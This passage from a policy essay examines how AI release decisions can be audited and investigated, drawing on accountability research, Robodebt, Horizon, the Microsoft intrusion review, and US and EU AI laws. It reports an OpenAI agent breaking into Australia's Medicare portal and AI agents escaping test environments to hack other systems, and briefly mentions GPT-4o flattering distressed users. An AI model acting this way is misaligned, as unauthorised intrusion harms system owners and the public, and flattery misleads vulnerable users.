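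Other estimates are too uncertain to check this way. Nobody may know whether disabled logging leads to a serious breach once in ten cases or once in a thousand, so nearly any figure would pass. The auditor should then report that the committee claimed more precision than its evidence allowed, and suggest a test that would narrow the range. The auditor should set the range before seeing the client's figure, to avoid the temptation to widen it until the figure fits.

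A range test can show that an estimate of risk was unreasonable, but not whether the risk was worth taking. Two competent executives with the same estimate may make different choices. Courts tend to give company directors some leeway on business decisions. An auditor can do the same by criticising a choice only when it broke a limit the company had set or when no informed person could sensibly defend it.

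### Process and outcome accountability

Since results can be so misleading, it seems natural to hold people to account for how they decide (*process accountability*) rather than for the results (*outcome accountability*). The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability often fails to improve thinking. People tend to agree with their audience when they know what it wants to hear, and to defend what they have done when they learn only after deciding that they will have to explain themselves.

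Accountability was most likely to make people think self-critically when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. The audience also had to care about accuracy, be more interested in the process than the outcome, and have a legitimate reason for asking. A release review could meet these conditions if the company announced it beforehand and the reviewers kept their opinions to themselves. An executive who knows that the reviewer favours caution or speed will probably write reasons to match.

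Holding people accountable for outcomes can also make them cling to a failing project, because abandoning it means admitting the original decision was wrong. A manager who will be judged on whether a product succeeds has a reason to keep selling it as warnings accumulate.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga, 2011) describes three later experiments that were less favourable to process accountability. People who had to justify their process made better judgements when they could simply add up separate pieces of evidence, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on another. Release decisions often involve this kind of dependence. A model's ability to write malicious code and its access to the internet may each be tolerable alone, but the combination may not be.

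*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), by Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, including Tetlock, reports the most relevant experiment. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters judged on accuracy forecast more accurately than those judged on how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those judged only on accuracy.

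These results are consistent with the case for judging rare decisions by their process. The forecasters answered many questions and learned the outcomes within months, so luck mostly evened out, whereas a company may never have enough catastrophes to learn from. It makes sense to score a release committee on its forecasts of complaints, delays and successful attacks, where outcomes are known quickly, and to judge its handling of catastrophic risks by the quality of its evidence and reasoning.

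### Performing for the auditor

People who are judged by their process can learn to appear to follow a good one. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the classic version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the public sector. Auditors usually couldn't judge teaching or medical care directly, so they checked the systems managers used to control the work, such as written procedures, targets and sign-offs. Power called this the "control of control".

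Organisations then had a reason to create things that auditors could check. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. In some places the audit paperwork had little to do with the real work, which went on as before. In others, the audit changed the work, as when professionals neglected whatever was hard to document. Either way, the public got reassurance that might not be justified. When an audited organisation failed, people usually demanded more auditing and seldom asked whether auditing could have prevented the failure.

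Suppose an auditor at an AI company recommends that every decision record include dissent. A year later, every record has a paragraph of mild dissent followed by a convincing reply. The auditor notes an improvement, but the real arguments took place beforehand by phone.

Companies also have legal reasons to be careful about what employees write. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta, ruling in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Staff had learned to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, and Google deleted internal chats after a day unless someone changed the setting. The case was about competition, but a company worried about lawsuits over safety would have the same incentive. If a tester writes "this model feels slightly off", a plaintiff's lawyer could use the message against the company. A manager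 may therefore ask the tester to raise such concerns in person, and the company then loses its best evidence that anyone was paying attention.

Employees also have reason to keep quiet because most warnings turn out to be unnecessary. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked 89 experienced auditors to evaluate a junior colleague who had noticed that a company's revenue was growing while its workforce shrank. The colleague did extra work to find out why and went over budget. The decision to investigate was equally sensible whatever the cause turned out to be, but on a scale from −5 to 5, the auditors gave an average rating of 3.26 when the work uncovered an error in the accounts and 1.65 when there was an innocent explanation.

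Half the evaluators saw a written explanation of why the extra work had been necessary, but it made no significant difference to their ratings. Simply rewarding people for speaking up isn't the answer either. North Carolina State University (2021) summarises three experiments by Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer on rewarding auditors for justified suspicions that had cost money to investigate but turned up nothing. The reward could make auditors less sceptical on later tasks, even when there were warning signs. The researchers attribute this to auditors seeing the reward as an unexpected gain that they were reluctant to risk.

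A company could expect false alarms and allow time for them in its schedule. If one safety hold in ten finds a serious fault and each hold causes a week's delay, the company is delayed ten weeks for each fault it catches. It can decide whether catching a fault is worth that delay without blaming the people behind the other nine holds. Managers should assess the people who call holds on whether the evidence justified them, preferably before anyone knows what the investigation found.

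Auditors can make good judgement harder to fake by relying less on documents written for them. Test logs, bug reports and messages about getting the product working are useful because people produced them mostly to do their jobs. Auditors can also privately show someone who objected the official summary of their objection and ask whether it matches what they said. A year of records with no serious disagreement is suspicious, as is a year in which every disagreement was settled before the meeting. Asking for less paperwork also helps, because a two-page record that someone uses to make the decision is more useful than 60 pages that a junior employee fills in afterwards.

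### Why imperfect reviews are still worth doing

Power's argument is strongest against audits that check only whether a control system exists, and weaker against a reviewer who investigates a particular decision. Many of the most useful findings don't require an opinion about whether the decision was wise. If a committee approved a launch on the basis of a test that nobody ran, the evidence was missing whether or not the launch went well. If a safety lead sent an objection on Monday and nobody opened it before the approval on Wednesday, the company ignored it. If the policy required two signatures and the record has one, somebody broke the rule. Reviewers can agree on these findings much more quickly than on whether a 2% risk was acceptable.

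These findings are also less vulnerable to outcome bias. In the pharmacy case, knowing that a child had been harmed might affect how severely a reviewer criticised the company for the nine days without transfers, but it would not change the dates.

People can falsify this kind of evidence, but it takes more effort than writing bland minutes. To hide the ignored objection, someone would have to alter the document log, the email system and the recollections of the person who objected. Carelessness is likely to be much more common than conspiracy, and a company that had merely been careless would probably not go that far.

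A reviewer can still miss a bad decision that followed every rule. The committee may have read all the evidence, answered each objection and signed where required, then accepted a risk that most informed people would have refused. To judge such a decision, the auditor has to rely on sealed ratings, forecast scores and reasonable ranges, and state how uncertain the verdict is. A finding that four of five reviewers would have delayed a release is modest, but a board that receives three such findings in a year has good reason to change who makes the decisions.

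## Investigations after something has gone wrong

A hired auditor or an embedded evaluator sees only what the company has agreed to show. After a serious failure, a government can set up an inquiry with the power to make people hand over documents and answer questions on oath. Investigators can check those answers against messages people sent at the time and publish the result. But such inquiries start late, cost a lot, and leave room for hindsight bias.

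### How Robodebt worked

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It did not use machine learning. The department took the income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly across fortnights. If the average was higher than the person had declared, and they didn't explain the difference online, the system treated the excess as undeclared income and could demand money back.

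A casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging turned this into A$1,000 every fortnight, so the worker seemed to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. By law, benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, so this worker owed nothing.

Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme described the change in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. It left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017, 76% of people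 who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging.

### The warnings and the decisions to continue

The Department of Social Services set welfare policy, and the Department of Human Services made the payments and collected the debts. Lawyers and tribunals repeatedly told one or both departments that averaging had no legal basis.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
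| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Human Services went on developing the proposal |
| February 2015 | A briefing told ministers that the law would have to change | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March said that no new law was needed and didn't mention averaging |
| January 2017 | A Human Services lawyer concluded that the law did not permit averaging | The department dropped its request for outside legal advice |
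| From 2017 | Tribunal members overturned individual debts because averaging couldn't prove them | Human Services corrected those cases, didn't appeal, and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Social Services left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no basis for averaging in the case of a student who had sued | Human Services reduced the student's debt to zero and later consulted the Solicitor-General |
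| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone in November |

The departments were also slow to share legal advice. According to Lawyers Weekly, the Royal Commission found that Human Services would probably have had reason to consult the Solicitor-General earlier if Social Services had shared the 2018 draft. Human Services then waited six weeks before passing on the Solicitor-General's advice.

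Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February 2015. *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023) recounts that by 26 February officials had drafted a proposal that reversed the briefing's legal advice. Changing the law would have required votes from other parties in the Senate. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had failed to ask why the advice had changed, and so had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

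By the start of 2017, newspapers had reported many plainly wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Ministers defended it instead, and it ran for almost three more years.

### Why the Ombudsman missed what the Royal Commission found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined Robodebt in early 2017. Social Services sent the Ombudsman a new legal opinion in favour of averaging but held back the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied it but said, incorrectly, that the scheme had since changed. Human Services staff contributed a good deal to the Ombudsman's report, which accepted that the system followed the law. Ministers cited the report against their critics for years, so a review that relied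 on the departments' explanations probably did more harm than no review would have done.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme began in August 2022, after a change of government. By its own account, it issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Greggery, the senior barrister assisting it, says the papers had more gaps than expected. If Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had made notes of an important meeting with Morrison in December 2014, she had since destroyed them. But an adviser had kept notes, which included the words "most excited" and "integrity package". Investigators could also see from successive drafts of the proposal that its wording had changed but its substance had not.

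The power to compel evidence has limits. Greggery was very sceptical of some witnesses who said they couldn't remember, but an inquiry can't force anyone to remember. The law also barred the commission from using officials' evidence to a Senate committee to question their honesty, even though anyone could watch that evidence online.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, some of which would help future reviewers. For example, it recommended that officials who decide not to finalise legal advice should have to record the decision and the reasons within three months. It also suggested a body to audit the technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use of automated decision-making. Such a body might have quickly noticed that averaging produced wrong debts, but its remit would not clearly have covered officials who hid legal advice.

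The Australian Government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, at least in principle, but said there were only 56 in total. It rejected the one that would have made Cabinet documents easier to obtain. Greggery found the rejection hard to understand, because the departments had used Cabinet confidentiality to refuse requests for Robodebt papers that didn't qualify for it.

### What happened to the people responsible

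The commission referred individuals to other bodies in a chapter that stayed sealed for more than two years. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* lists those bodies, including the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission and the agency that governs the public service.

The public service inquiry finished in September 2024. It found 97 breaches of the code of conduct by 12 people, according to ACOSS, the national body for community welfare organisations. Parliament had changed the law in August to let the inquiry cover former department heads. The Australian Public Service Commission named two, Campbell and Renée Leon, but could not punish them because they had left. Information Age reports that officials who were still serving were demoted or fined but kept their jobs.

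The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that it argued it could not impose sanctions and that the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct. An inspector then found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner began an investigation in April 2025.

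The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published eleven years after Cabinet approved the scheme, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the Commission attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

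The Royal Commission had been harsher than the anti-corruption commission about several of the four. In the sealed chapter it found, for example, that Campbell had been knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee. The two bodies applied different tests, since someone can fail in their duties without being corrupt. Both also had to infer what people had known and intended, and the power to compel evidence didn't always help. The Royal Commission had found that Campbell told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a critical report. When the anti-corruption commission demanded any record of that instruction, PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded it.

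Nobody faces prosecution as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission explains that the admissible evidence was too weak for a criminal case because a court could not use key admissions the two officials had made to investigators.

The inquiry helped the victims more than its disciplinary results suggest. They had settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021, on top of refunds. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. In June 2026 a judge approved up to A$475 million in further compensation, which will be paid by taxpayers rather than by the people who made the decisions. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more,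 claimed from about 433,000 people.

### The Dutch benefits scandal and the Horizon inquiry

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. A self-learning model chose which applications staff should check, using whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its inputs. But people decided what to do with a parent who had made a mistake. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't document a small part of the cost might have to repay a whole year's benefit.

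A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The main failure of judgement was a lack of proportion, and many institutions shared it. Parliament had passed the law, and the highest administrative court had upheld the harsh interpretation of it until 2019. An auditor who checked only whether officials followed that interpretation would have found no fault with them.

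Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was conventional software, not machine learning. From 1999 it showed false shortfalls at local branches, and more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on its data. The failure was excessive trust in the software, backed by an organisation with strong reasons not to question it, since doubts about the software would also cast doubt on the convictions.

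The Horizon inquiry began in 2020 without the power to compel evidence and gained it in 2021. Its chair, Wyn Williams, published the first volume of the final report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office staff, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept claiming that the system's data was always accurate.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

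An outside board can also judge a private company's decisions. In 2023, hackers linked to China got into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including that of the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the intrusion. President Joe Biden had ordered the creation of the board, a group of federal officials and private security experts, in 2021. The board concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was "inadequate".

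The board supported that verdict by citing specific decisions Microsoft had made. The hackers had used a digital signing key from 2016, which should no longer have worked. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused an outage, and it had no automatic alert for old keys. The board compared this with the practice of other large cloud companies, some of which replaced keys automatically, and this makes its criticism much fairer than if it had relied on hindsight alone.

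The board also examined what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023, the company published a theory of how the hackers got the key. It later found no evidence for an important part of the theory, but did not correct its statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

The board had no power to compel evidence, so it relied on Microsoft's cooperation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft also tied part of senior executives' pay to security. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

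### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, and then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

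OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, and it offered a briefing.

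Services Australia, which had run Robodebt under its former name, first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The government therefore heard nothing for 83 days, a period made up of two delays. For up to 54 days, OpenAI's security team may not have known what the agent had done. Investigators could ask who decided how closely to monitor agents inside the company. For at least another 29 days, people at OpenAI knew and had not told the agency. They may have been checking the facts or working through many similar cases. OpenAI's internal messages could show whether they were, who decided when to tell the agency, and why they used a public inbox to report a breach of a government system. A legal deadline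 for reporting incidents would probably have shortened only the second delay, because such deadlines often start when a company learns of a problem.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed in a speech at the United Nations that an OpenAI agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been compromised.

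The Australian government ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). It also set up a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The emails and texts became public in November because a senator had asked for them. They show in detail what officials did in September, but they can't replace OpenAI's own records from August.

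### Learning and blame

Aviation investigators try to prevent future accidents and leave blame to others, as international rules explicitly require. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors can still bring a case with their own evidence, as they did against the safety driver in the Uber crash.

Protecting what people tell investigators is meant to help them speak more freely, since their words won't be used against them. After an aircraft crashed at an air show in Shoreham, England, in 2015 and killed 11 people, police asked for evidence that accident investigators had collected. The High Court let them have film from cockpit cameras but not the pilot's statements to the investigators. The distinction is sensible because the film existed whatever the pilot chose to say.

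Protecting people who report their mistakes can greatly increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that let air traffic controllers report their mistakes confidentially and, in most cases, without punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety group, says that reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection doesn't explain the whole increase.

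A no-blame inquiry is a poor fit for people who deceive investigators. Robodebt was not mainly a series of honest mistakes, and a purely no-blame inquiry would have offered little to the families of people who had killed themselves. Even the anti-corruption commission had to choose between learning and punishment, because it could make officials answer its questions, but a criminal court that needed their admissions could not then use them.

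The best compromise for AI is probably to protect employees who promptly report honest mistakes, but not anyone who lies, destroys records or knowingly ignores a serious danger. Investigators can still criticise the company. The Cyber Safety Review Board severely criticised Microsoft's decisions without trying to decide which employee deserved punishment.

### A standing investigator for AI incidents

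In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the American transport investigators. A permanent body could begin work within days, while logs still exist and people remember what happened. The Robodebt inquiry began more than seven years after Cabinet approved the scheme, and might never have happened without a change of government. A permanent body could also investigate near misses such as the Medicare breach, which seems to have done little direct harm. Few governments would hold a royal commission into it, but similar decisions could do serious harm next time.

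The investigating body should be separate from any AI regulator so that it can criticise the regulator too. Much of the Robodebt report concerns oversight bodies that failed to stop the scheme.

AI companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, as they did with embedded evaluators, and narrow redactions could again address most of that concern. Legal advice is a harder problem. The Robodebt inquiry could publish the Solicitor-General's advice because the government had waived its right to keep it confidential. A company that had received a similar warning could refuse to waive that right, and investigators might never learn what its lawyers had said.

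Few people understand frontier models well, and AI companies can pay them more than a government can. American air accident investigators deal with a similar shortage by having manufacturers' engineers help under government supervision, although this gives manufacturers some influence over the technical work. AI investigators would also need the exact version of the model and its logs. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. The shortage of experts matters less for investigating human decisions. The Robodebt inquiry employed almost 40 people over its life, many of them lawyers, and its most important evidence was emails, drafts and testimony.

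Employees may say less, and write less down, if they expect an investigator to read their messages. Protecting what they tell investigators would help with interviews, but it wouldn't make them more candid in writing. Protecting written records as well would give companies an easy way to hide evidence from courts. I think investigators should accept some loss of candour in emails in exchange for being able to read them.

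Such a body would also need protection from the government. The Cyber Safety Review Board's members were easy to dismiss because the board was created by executive order and they had no secure terms. Creating the new body by statute, with its own budget and fixed terms for its members, would make interference harder but not impossible. Congress had given members of the National Transportation Safety Board fixed terms, but President Trump still removed its vice-chairman in May 2025.

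## What regulators can do when a review finds fault

Most findings about AI failures will come from routine audits rather than royal commissions, and they change something only if a person with authority receives them and acts. Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework that a board committee will see the test results before every major release, but an auditor finds that in March the chief executive released a model two days before the committee met. The finding could become public or reach a regulator. The regulator could order the company to change its process, check later that it has, seek a fine, or take the model off the market. Most current laws provide for only one or two of these steps.

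### Where a finding gets stuck

Illinois is the best place to trace what happens after a review finds fault, because its law is the first in the United States to require an outside audit of large AI developers. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties, but not audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed SB 315, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July 2026. Under the act, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible, so the audit covers some governance as well as compliance.

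The missed committee meeting should therefore appear in the report. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, but it may remove only certain kinds of material, such as trade secrets and details that would endanger security, and it must explain why. The Act gives officials no right to demand the full text. Legislators evidently thought the state might hold some unredacted copies, because they exempted such copies from freedom of information requests.

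Officials must review reports of critical safety incidents, but they don't have to read audit reports. If someone in the attorney general's office does read this one, the state can sue the company for breaking its own framework and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Nobody can order the company to hold the committee meeting first next time. The company doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendation, and next year's auditor, who may come from another firm, doesn't have to check whether it did.

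Suppose instead that the framework never mentioned a committee, and the auditor finds that the head of safety has no power to refuse a release. This is probably the more serious weakness, and it belongs in the assessment of empowerment. But the company has broken no promise, so there may be nothing to sue over, and the only certain consequence is that the finding will be published.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm like Accenture, which helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, could audit Anthropic.

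### California, New York and Illinois compared

California's law came first, and the other two states copied much of it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they review risks and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also follow the framework, and can face a penalty if they don't.

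SB 53 covers conduct as well as documents, but only conduct that the company has chosen to promise. A developer that promises a board review and skips it has broken the law, while one that promises to "consider appropriate review" can hardly violate it, so the law rewards vague drafting. The main safeguard is that developers must publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

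California doesn't require independent audits, which might catch a skipped review. Legislators dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The attorney general will therefore have to hear about a skipped review from an employee, a journalist or the company itself.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no audit requirement either. Its advantage is a permanent office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which developers pay for and which can write rules. The office may consider asking for further information, including about what followed a critical incident, so it could perhaps obtain decision records without a new statute. To get this far, the legislature accepted an amendment that cut the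 maximum penalties by 90%, from the original $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach decisions? | Only through the company's own published framework, which it must follow | The same, though the framework must go into detail | The same, and an auditor also assesses internal controls and senior staff's authority |
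| Who audits? | Nobody | Nobody | A third party that the developer hires every year from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports? | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | The new office, within 72 hours | The emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
| Who enforces? | Attorney general | Attorney general; the office can fine developers that fail to register | Attorney general; the agency can fine developers that fail to register |
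| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Whistleblower section? | Yes | No | Yes |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit a significant new obligation. But the first auditors may have little past compliance to examine, because the duty to have a framework and the duty to have it audited both begin in Illinois on 1 January 2028.

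The penalties are tiny for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A lawsuit would probably hurt a developer more through publicity and the disclosure of internal documents than through the penalty itself.

All three states also define a critical safety incident so narrowly that the Medicare breach would probably not have counted. An incident qualifies only if someone died or was injured, a catastrophe happened, or a model deceived its own developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. As far as anyone has disclosed, none of these happened when the agent broke into the Medicare portal, so even a 72-hour deadline would not have started.

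### Whistleblowers as a source of evidence

Published frameworks don't show who objected to a release or what answer they got. Employees have this information, and SB 53 protects some of them when they report it. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, and the company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them.

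Contracts have been an obstacle to staff speaking out. In 2024 it emerged that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity back, and it dropped the terms.

Large developers in California must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who files a report gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any director a report accuses. This produces dated evidence, so a director who received a report in April would struggle to tell an investigator in September that the warning never arrived.

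SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove too. An employee has to show that speaking up more likely than not contributed to, say, a dismissal. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the internal channel and the ban on retaliation but not these rules of proof. RAISE has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York depend on general employment law.

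The protection is narrow. The danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so someone who had reported that GPT-4o was flattering distressed users would probably have fallen outside it. A federal draft from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would also protect contractors and former employees, and offer reinstatement with double back pay. But it would protect only people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of federal law on AI, whereas California also covers those who report a dangerous decision that was legal.

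A whistleblower is only one witness, and may have misunderstood the decision or resent the person who made it. Whistleblowers can help most by showing investigators where to look. One who can name the meeting, the date and the people in the room may save them months of work, if the investigators have the power to obtain the minutes.

### The European Commission's powers and inquiries

The European Commission can do much more than any American state. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer for documents and information. If the answers aren't enough, or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and this may include access to source code. It can then require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a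 serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. The Commission can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect or misleading information, so whoever drafts the reply has a good reason to check it.

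The Commission can thus handle a finding at every stage, from requesting documents to having the model withdrawn. Whether it examines human decisions depends on what it asks for. It could ask a company that signed the Code of Practice which executive monitors systemic risk, and whether that person also runs research. But the AI Act as adopted in 2024 did not expressly give the Commission power to inspect a model developer's offices or interview its staff, both of which it can do under the EU's law on online platforms. It will therefore rely heavily on written records and what companies choose to explain.

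The first test of the European Commission's powers is coming soon. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, via Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

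Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. They have a point, since the Act mostly doesn't apply to a model until the developer puts it on the market. But the exemption for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that is breaking into somebody else's server is plainly operating in those conditions. If the lawyers' reading prevails, Europe's strongest powers won't cover some of the most consequential decisions a developer makes, such as how much freedom to give an unreleased agent.

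### The Federal Trade Commission and its assessors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require people to testify. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had begun its investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

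The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which doesn't depend on any AI statute. If a company tells customers it never releases a model without certain checks and then skips them, the FTC may be able to treat the promise as deceptive. A voluntary framework can become enforceable this way, although the agency has to show the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them.

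In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of putting facial recognition into hundreds of stores without properly considering the risk of misidentifying people or testing the system's accuracy. Staff had followed, searched or publicly accused customers whom the software wrongly matched to suspected shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Much like a governance audit, the complaint set out what managers had failed to ask, test and monitor.

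The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it negotiates an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Many orders require an independent assessor. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and judged them effective. During those two years, Facebook learned from a newspaper report that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data harvested from its users, though the full scale came out only in 2018.

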